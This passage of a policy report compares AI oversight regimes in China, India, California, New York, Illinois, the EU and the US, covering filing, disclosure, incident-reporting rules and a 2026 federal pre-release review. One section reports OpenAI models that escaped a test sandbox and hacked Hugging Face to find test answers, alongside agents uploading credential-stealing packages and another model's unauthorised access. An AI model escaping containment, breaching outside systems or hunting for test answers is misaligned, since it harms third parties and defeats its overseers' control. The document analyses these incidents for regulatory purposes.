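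Rivals learn much less than the regulator. The lists include each service's name, owner, province and approval date, sometimes with a short description. Cedar's competitors would learn that its chatbot exists and has passed, but not which questions it failed at first. But they can read the national standard, and so can a company that has never applied. This is an advantage over a system like the one in *Certified Safe*, where officials write separate requirements for each model. It would be a bigger advantage if the standard covered the whole process, but lawyers told Bit Wise that procedures were poorly formalised and could change within three months.

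### Content and dangerous capabilities

Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that most of the testing concerns content, though the CAC has not published what its testers do. The interim measures require output to be consistent with "core socialist values", and the 31 risks include incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. These risks concern harmful output, not a model's skill at hacking or biology.

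The two kinds of test can overlap. A tester might ask Cedar's chatbot how to make a weapon and check that it refuses. But a refusal does not show whether the underlying model is able to answer. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The pass mark is also wrong for dangerous capabilities. The technical document of February 2024, from which the national standard developed, required 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable. One bad answer in ten may be tolerable for offensive language, but a single useful answer about how to attack a power station could be enough for an attacker.

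Chinese institutions study dangerous capabilities mostly outside the process of granting permission for release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The institute rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code. Such findings are much closer to what Western governments want to know about frontier models, and the institute obtained them without the power to keep a model off the market.

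The filing process could also miss a dangerous model. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* says that companies generally don't have to file services for their own employees, and that officials judge closed services for business customers case by case. If a Chinese developer built a model like Mythos Preview and gave it only to its staff and a few partners, it might never have to file.

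The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can already demand access to a model before release and block its launch, which a new American agency would need a law to do. If the CAC decided to test for capabilities such as hacking, it would still need a different set of questions and people who could tell whether a model was good at hacking.

### Who has completed the process

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of filed services, reports 1,245 completed filings and 955 product registrations by 31 October 2026. The end-2025 figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the end-2024 figures are those totals minus the 2025 additions.

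| Date | Services with a completed filing | Registered products |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Local offices registered 112 products a month in those two months. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications, and that August the CAC's head promised to make filing cheaper for companies. Officials now handle far more applications, but the figures do not show whether they examine each one as carefully as before.

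Private companies have filed most of the models. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* gives the most detailed count of owners. It combined the generative AI filings with the generative entries in the older registry and found 3,739 tools from around 2,000 companies in April 2025. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, Tencent had 52 and Baidu 24. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two younger developers of large models, had three each. Organisations with ties to the state had about 22 per cent of the total.

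Foreign companies had 0.5 per cent, or about 19 tools. AppInChina reports that foreign-owned companies can find approval difficult. Apple's AI features for phones completed the process in July 2026, more than twenty months after their American launch. 金融界's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) lists them alongside phone services from Huawei, vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia. Apple will reportedly rely on Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Finding Chinese partners may have taken up part of the delay, so the delay does not show how long the review lasted.

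### Large companies and newer laboratories

China's filing process takes a few months, but it has evidently not stopped well-funded new laboratories from reaching the frontier in China. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun were all founded in 2023, the year the interim measures took effect. The last three made a list of China's top 50 AI companies reported in Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026).

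Local governments also pay companies to complete the filing. Qian found that dozens of cities offered one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, or about $71,500 to $715,000. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The highest rewards could cover the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax, a young developer, spent on rented computing to train its M1 model.

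Suppose Cedar spends $200,000 a month on salaries and rent and waits five months for approval. The delay would cost it $1 million, and the Xuhui reward would cover more than 70 per cent of that. But Cedar would receive the money only after approval, and a start-up with four months' cash would go bankrupt before then. A large company could afford to wait even without the reward.

The support is also uneven. Five provinces account for over 80 per cent of the models and products in Qian's data, and most of the five can afford the largest subsidies. A founder in a poorer province may get less money and deal with officials who have handled fewer applications. Shenzhen, one of the richest cities, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. If a company can claim for every product, Alibaba could claim far more often than DeepSeek.

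The process probably favours companies that have been through it before, because they are more likely to know the officials they consult informally and the requirements that aren't written down. Carpenter's model of drug approval predicts the same advantage even without regulatory capture. Qian notes that Z.ai and MiniMax filed nearly a year before other start-ups, and takes this as a sign of technical readiness and skill with regulators. Both are small compared with Alibaba, so smaller companies can have this advantage too.

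The lighter registration lets small companies sell an AI product without testing a model themselves, and the jump in registrations suggests that many want to. But it also gives them a reason to rent a filed model from a larger developer instead of adapting one of their own. The sources differ on whether a company needs the full filing to run an unmodified open-weight model on its own computers. AppInChina says it does, while Qian counts this with the products that use other people's models. If AppInChina is right, a small company that wants to avoid the long wait has to send its users' data to a bigger one.

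Bit Wise suggests that some developers might also concentrate on business customers, for whom the hurdles are lower, or launch overseas while they wait for permission. Either choice would reduce competition for Chinese consumers, even if regulators never refused an application.

### What the counts leave out

The CAC publishes approvals but not refusals, so the pass rate is unknown. The 1,245 approvals would be a pass rate of 96 per cent if there had been 1,300 applicants, but 25 per cent if there had been 5,000. Even a list of refusals might not help much, because a company cannot really fail, according to one lawyer who spoke to Bit Wise. It adjusts the model and tries again, possibly for a very long time, much like a drug company that receives a "not approvable" letter from the FDA.

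The Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had completed the approval process and some 168 had not. Academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had approval, more than 100 other models also lacked it, though some of their developers may not have applied.

The lists do not cover everything on sale. In July 2026 the CAC said it had acted against more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is more than six times the number of services and products on its two lists at the end of October. Some of the 14,000 may have completed the filing and then broken a different rule, so not all of them were necessarily unlicensed. But small developers who ignore the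 process can evidently reach users, at least for a while.

Subsidies distort the counts in the opposite direction. A company may file a product it would otherwise have kept for business customers, or file in Shanghai instead of a neighbouring province, to collect the subsidy. Trivium China suspects that most of the 971 tools that their developers call "large models" are lightly adapted copies of a few well-known ones.

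The main difficulty is that nobody knows what would have happened without the rules. AI grew quickly in many countries after 2023, and in China DeepSeek's cheap, capable open-weight models gave thousands of companies new models to build on. Qian found a surge of approved products about three months after R1 and of approved models about six months after it, roughly as expected if companies had rushed to apply and then waited. The surge shows a rise in demand that would have happened with or without a filing requirement.

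Rogers could estimate the effect of lighter rules on medical devices because the FDA relaxed them for some types and not for others. But China's interim measures applied to public services throughout the country from the same day. A researcher might compare Beijing, where officials say they have shortened the wait, with provinces where they have not, or follow similar products for consumers and for businesses. Either study would need companies' application dates, including those of companies that gave up.

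### India's permission rule of March 2024

India tried to introduce a permission requirement much more suddenly. In an advisory issued on 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told internet platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models available to Indian users. Platforms also had to label these models as fallible and warn users with a pop-up that the output might be wrong, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

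The ministry issued the advisory only weeks before national elections, after Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Like China's officials, the ministry was mainly worried about output, including bias and threats to the integrity of the election, and wasn't trying to find out about dangerous capabilities.

It is unclear which models the advisory covered, because every language model makes mistakes and "unreliable" could have meant all of them. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* recounts that critics feared waiting for permission would stifle start-ups, and pointed out that the ministry had left several key terms undefined. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW.

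Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, then explained that only "significant" technology firms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt, as reported in Candid.Technology's *India mandates government approval for AI models; issues clarification after uproar*. A start-up could not safely rely on this. Under India's internet rules, a social media company is "significant" once it has five million registered users, but the minister's statement did not make that a legal test for AI developers. Investors would also have known that the government could easily withdraw an exemption that existed only in a minister's statement.

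On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version kept the labels and the warnings about unlawful content, but platforms no longer needed permission. They also no longer had to report to the ministry on what they had done to comply, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. Those reports had been due on 16 March and would have been the ministry's main source of information.

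Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, regards the reversal as evidence of an agile government. It was quick and spared start-ups a long dispute. But if the ministry had consulted developers first, it would probably have heard the same objections without alarming them, and it could have defined "unreliable" before anyone had to comply.

India has since moved further from requiring permission. The ministry's November 2025 governance guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and advise against a separate AI law for now. In February 2026 the ministry amended its internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. These labels help users recognise such material, but do not show officials what a new model can do.

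### Two governments with different means

Neither government had a statute that clearly gave it a veto over AI models. China had binding rules from seven agencies, and officials treated a duty to file as a duty to obtain approval. A broader AI law had been in the State Council's plans since 2023 but had not passed when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) was published. India's ministry had only an advisory. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) explains that the ministry linked it to the precautions that platforms must take under the internet rules. Platforms that neglect these precautions can lose their protection from liability for what users post. This is a serious threat to a social network but is poorly suited to a company that sells its own model.

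The difference in administrative capacity was larger. When China began to test chatbots, the CAC already had a registry, provincial offices and years of experience in controlling online content. It could tell Cedar where to apply and what to submit. India's advisory named no tests and set no deadline for the government's answer, so a company that applied could not have known how long it would wait. Had the ministry kept the rule, it could not have approved any covered model until it hired examiners.

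India's minister would also have exempted small companies, whatever they built, while China exempts any developer's model if the public cannot use it. China also offers a shorter process for products that rely on a model already filed. A Chinese start-up with its own public chatbot gets no exemption for being small, so the regulator sees the chatbot before launch and the start-up bears the delay. Under the Indian exemption, the same start-up could have launched immediately, and officials would have learned about its model only when the public did.

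## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), at the time the most prominent American attempt to regulate frontier models. The bill went well beyond disclosure, though it would not have required developers to get a licence. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have had to submit a plan for preventing "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have owed a duty of reasonable care, and the attorney general could have sued them if they breached it and a disaster followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a further requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have put duties on data-centre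 owners and auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also feared that a fixed threshold would soon catch ordinary models while missing small, efficient ones with worrying abilities. Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify".

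Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for disasters. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and removed companies' assessments of their internal models from public view. Legislators added compulsory independent audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote.

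The law has two tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP must publish a transparency report before releasing it. The report must include the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it believes someone is in imminent danger of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025).

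Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

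Legislators did not define a good framework. A California Assembly committee explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with the risks. A developer could presumably comply by admitting that it does not test for a particular danger. This might alarm customers who read it, and such reactions are roughly how disclosure laws work when they are effective.

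### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill that also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and had a threshold based on the cost of computing. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) recounts that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. When the law takes effect in January 2027, New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

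Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that uses the same thresholds. It also requires the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026). California's legislature passed two audit bills in August 2026. All three states let developers meet some of their duties by complying with equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), though Congress has also considered proposals to override state laws altogether.

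### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models than the state laws and requires more of their developers. Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for officials, give businesses the information they need to build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. Certain open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

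The heavier duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Otherwise it must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This is the closest equivalent in force to the lapsed American reporting rule. Larch, the imaginary developer with a 100-day run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would cross the EU's threshold at the end of the second day. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission by day 16, and probably earlier, because it would know from its own plans that the run would cross the threshold. California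 has no such requirement, so its officials might first learn of the model from the transparency report that Larch published at release.

| Law | Models covered | Who has the full duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Optional |
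| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Every year, for the largest developers |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP; officials can add smaller models | Every developer of a covered model | The Act does not require one |

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Officials can demand documents, examine a model themselves and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This gives the EU something like the off-switch Hadfield proposed, although developers don't need the AI Office's permission to launch a model.

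### What the laws have revealed so far

California's SB 53 had been in force for ten months when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examined how the state should implement it. The study treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and acting too late if they wait, so the law first requires companies to disclose more of what they know.

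The public part of that evidence, the frameworks and transparency reports, lets outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 does not forbid this, but it requires a large developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and give its reasons.

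Cal OES sees more, but it is hard to know how much more because the public gets only yearly totals of incident reports, and the first are not due until 2027. The internal-use summaries could be the most valuable part of the law, because they cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. If Anthropic had reported by calendar quarter, its summary for January to March 2026 would have been due on 31 March, five weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview widely and one week before it announced the model.

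Even then, the summary might have contained little information. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to make. It can therefore limit what Cal OES learns by making less careful assessments. A capability test under a licence creates the same incentive, but the incentive here is weaker because Cal OES cannot block a model, whatever the summary contains.

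Rival developers learn the least from incident reports. Cal OES may share the reports with other parts of the state government and with federal officials, but not with another developer exposed to the same failure. New York's reports will also be confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials but not start-ups.

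*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues broadly agree but put more weight on verification. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state will need experts for this, and AI companies need them too. One of the study's writers has since joined Cal OES, and another, Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, now works at OpenAI.

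### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was a hard test of the laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a closed environment connected to the outside only through a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. About 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part in the attack.

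Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July, and OpenAI published one within days. A reporting duty could not have informed officials much sooner, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to KQED, the law also expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It is also uncertain whether the main model involved, which was unreleased, had used enough computation to count as a frontier model. An earlier draft of SB 53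 might have covered the incident, but legislators narrowed the definition to incidents that cause harm.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) shows that it is debatable whether it had to. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written before the EU added rules for general-purpose models. It lists deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly cover the break-in, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

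The other difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the incident. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including what the unreleased model did. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report anything to the AI Office.

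Another incident occurred in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew about this and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

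Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests for information in October to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

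Cal OES could not have followed up in this way, because SB 53 gives it no power to order an investigation or a second report. According to LawAI, a developer has to give only a brief account of what happened and when, why the law covers it, and whether the company was using the model internally. LaRoche finds that none of the three state laws specifies what evidence a developer must keep. The European requests show that an agency can press for answers without the power to approve models first, though it needs a legal right to ask.

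A licence to release models would not have helped much either, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model that behaved worst. A licence to develop models might have helped more, but only if it had set conditions for containing them during tests.

The incident has changed some minds in California. An executive order told state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like this one. LawAI wants developers to report cyber-attacks by their models, stolen weights and escapes from control, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would also have to keep the evidence for five years and report near misses. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES warn other developers confidentially, which would give smaller companies some of the knowledge they now lack. On 22 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 a year earlier, asked the state to monitor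 models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026).

Companies still have some reason not to disclose incidents. When KQED wrote about the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and the AI Office is now questioning both. Other developers may have had no such failures, or may have chosen not to disclose them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests also protecting companies from penalties when they report, as aviation regulators do.

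### Who falls below the line

Smaller developers avoid most of these costs because of the laws' thresholds. Under the state laws, a company that trains nothing above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has no duties. A company above that threshold with revenue of $500 million or less must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but does not need a framework or internal-use summaries. The EU has no revenue test, so a small company with a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has the same basic duties as Google.

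Meta's Llama 3.1, at about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American one. DeepSeek's V3 is below both. EU officials can individually designate a model below their threshold if they think it poses a systemic risk, an option that the states lack.

Few developers will stay below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for long. Grok 3 was the first model to exceed that threshold, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. SB 1047 eventually addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing. SB 53 relies on its revenue test instead, so its heaviest duties would still fall on a few large companies even if 200 models exceeded the threshold.

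A company close to a threshold may try to stay under it. A developer that trimmed a planned run of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 5 per cent would avoid every duty in SB 53, save about $5 million at 2023 prices and probably lose very little capability. Companies have less reason to stay under the revenue threshold. If the full duties cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, they would take 0.4 per cent of revenue from a company that had just passed $500 million, and hardly any company would turn away $10 million of sales to save that amount.

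But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. The entrant in the earlier illustration, which had raised $2 billion and earned $50 million a year, could train a model as powerful as any incumbent's and never have to send Cal OES a summary of how it used that model internally. A laboratory that sells nothing and uses its best model only internally, for research, would also be exempt. Exempting these developers to level costs directly reduces what regulators can see, even though the entrant could easily have afforded the paperwork.

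The fines, by contrast, can take a larger share of revenue from the entrant than from the incumbent. A $1 million penalty is 0.002 per cent of the incumbent's $50 billion revenue and 2 per cent of the entrant's $50 million. Europe's maximum of 3 per cent would cost the incumbent $1.5 billion, but the alternative maximum of €15 million means the entrant could lose about a third of a year's revenue.

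California also tries to help newcomers directly. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It will offer free or cheap computing to start-ups and researchers, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. This would help a company that can't afford chips far more than an exemption from writing a safety framework would.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

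Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any threshold based on a model's training computation will fail. Their main evidence is o1, the frontier model OpenAI released in the same month as Newsom's veto. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, rather than building the enormous model many people had expected. It did much better on mathematics and coding when it had longer to think, and training computation doesn't measure that thinking time. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

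Training computation is also hard to count. It isn't obvious whether to include the computation developers use when one model writes training data for another, or the computation lost when a run fails halfway and restarts from an earlier point. A harder case would be a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Each state could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in New York and exempt in California. Officials who suspected a company of choosing the most convenient answer would have to audit its training records, which would cost both the state and the company money with no obvious gain in safety.

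Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the rules to large developers as whole companies. A company might be covered if it spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, which accountants can check. A covered company would be accountable for all its work on frontier AI, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. Banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind, because their products also change faster than regulators can define them.

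The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. Under a rule for companies, OpenAI would have had to report what its models did, regardless of how much computation the unreleased model had used or whether it was on the European market. LawAI makes a similar recommendation for SB 53. It would keep the threshold for deciding which companies count as frontier developers, but require those companies to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training.

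SB 53's revenue test already makes it partly a law about companies. Replacing revenue with spending would bring in a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. If the laboratory spent $1 billion a year, the hypothetical $2 million compliance cost would add 0.2 per cent, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. A spending test would still miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply, and companies might move spending to partners to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and their uses would still have a role. Such rules could, for example, cover a cheap but dangerous model based on its capabilities, once officials have found out that it exists.

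## The US government's pre-release review of 2026

The state and European laws let the developer decide when to release a model. In the summer of 2026 the US government began taking part in that decision, although Congress had passed no law requiring it to.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, traces the change to Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic released that model only to selected organisations. Nobody had ordered the company to do this, and officials could not count on the next developer making the same choice. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cyber abilities of advanced AI.

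The order gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to set up classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) would administer them. The tests would measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, whereas Biden's order had used a threshold based on computation. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred a threshold based on ability, but he had not suggested keeping it secret.

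The other task was to write a voluntary framework for developers. A developer would ask officials whether its model was covered. If so, it would give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners get the model first and the order does not limit how long they may have it to themselves.

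Trump's order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and doesn't stop them from using other powers they already have.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had run Biden's survey of developers, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners working inside the United States. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier.

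Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. A letter from five Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), notes that the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards.

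Anthropic and the department negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. The government had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had requested this. Altman called it "bad news" on social media and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale the next day, 13 days later than planned.

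Google announced on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and it reported no delay. Many in the industry had supported Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. By the end of June, some of them wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### Seven unpublished pages

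Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Two days later an unnamed White House official declined to describe it to reporters, saying that although it was unclassified, that did not mean the White House would "broadcast" its contents to everyone. On 4 August staff went over the framework with a group of AI companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions as saying that only companies in the process would get the details.

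Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from people who were briefed that day. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified tests may partly settle what these terms mean, but developers can't plan around a score because they aren't allowed to know it.

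Axios also reported that a mixture of officials would carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge. The administration has not published the number of reviewers or their qualifications. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work and with what resources. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine major models before and after release, but these did not cover every frontier developer.

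A review by several agencies can draw on more kinds of expertise, such as the NSA's knowledge of hacking and the Treasury's knowledge of banks. But involving several agencies also makes it harder for a developer to find out who can approve a release, which was one of the questions the senators asked in their letter. A company with a Washington office and several former officials on its payroll can find out more easily than one without them.

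### How much officials would see, and when

Unlike any American disclosure law, the framework gives officials access to the model itself, so they can run their own tests instead of reading the developer's account of its tests. The Congressional Research Service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results.

The framework's timing is less impressive. If it had existed when Anthropic built Mythos Preview, and the company had offered the model for the full 30 days before announcing it on 7 April, officials would have received it on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it widely. That is three weeks before a quarterly summary under California's law would have arrived, but months after a registry of training runs would have shown that the model was coming.

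In practice, companies might deliver their models even later, because officials encouraged them to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This keeps reviewers from spending time on a model that the developer will change or abandon. But by then the developer has paid for the training and probably promised the product to customers, so an official who finds a problem has to ask for a costly change just before release. Fixing safeguards may take days, but removing a skill that the model acquired in training is much harder.

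Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and that the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that the developer's own staff would lose some access to their best model while the government examined it. If so, the review would restrict internal use, which most laws barely regulate. It would also give a developer a reason to delay submission, because its engineers could use the model freely for three months before submitting it, then go back to an older one only for the final 30 days.

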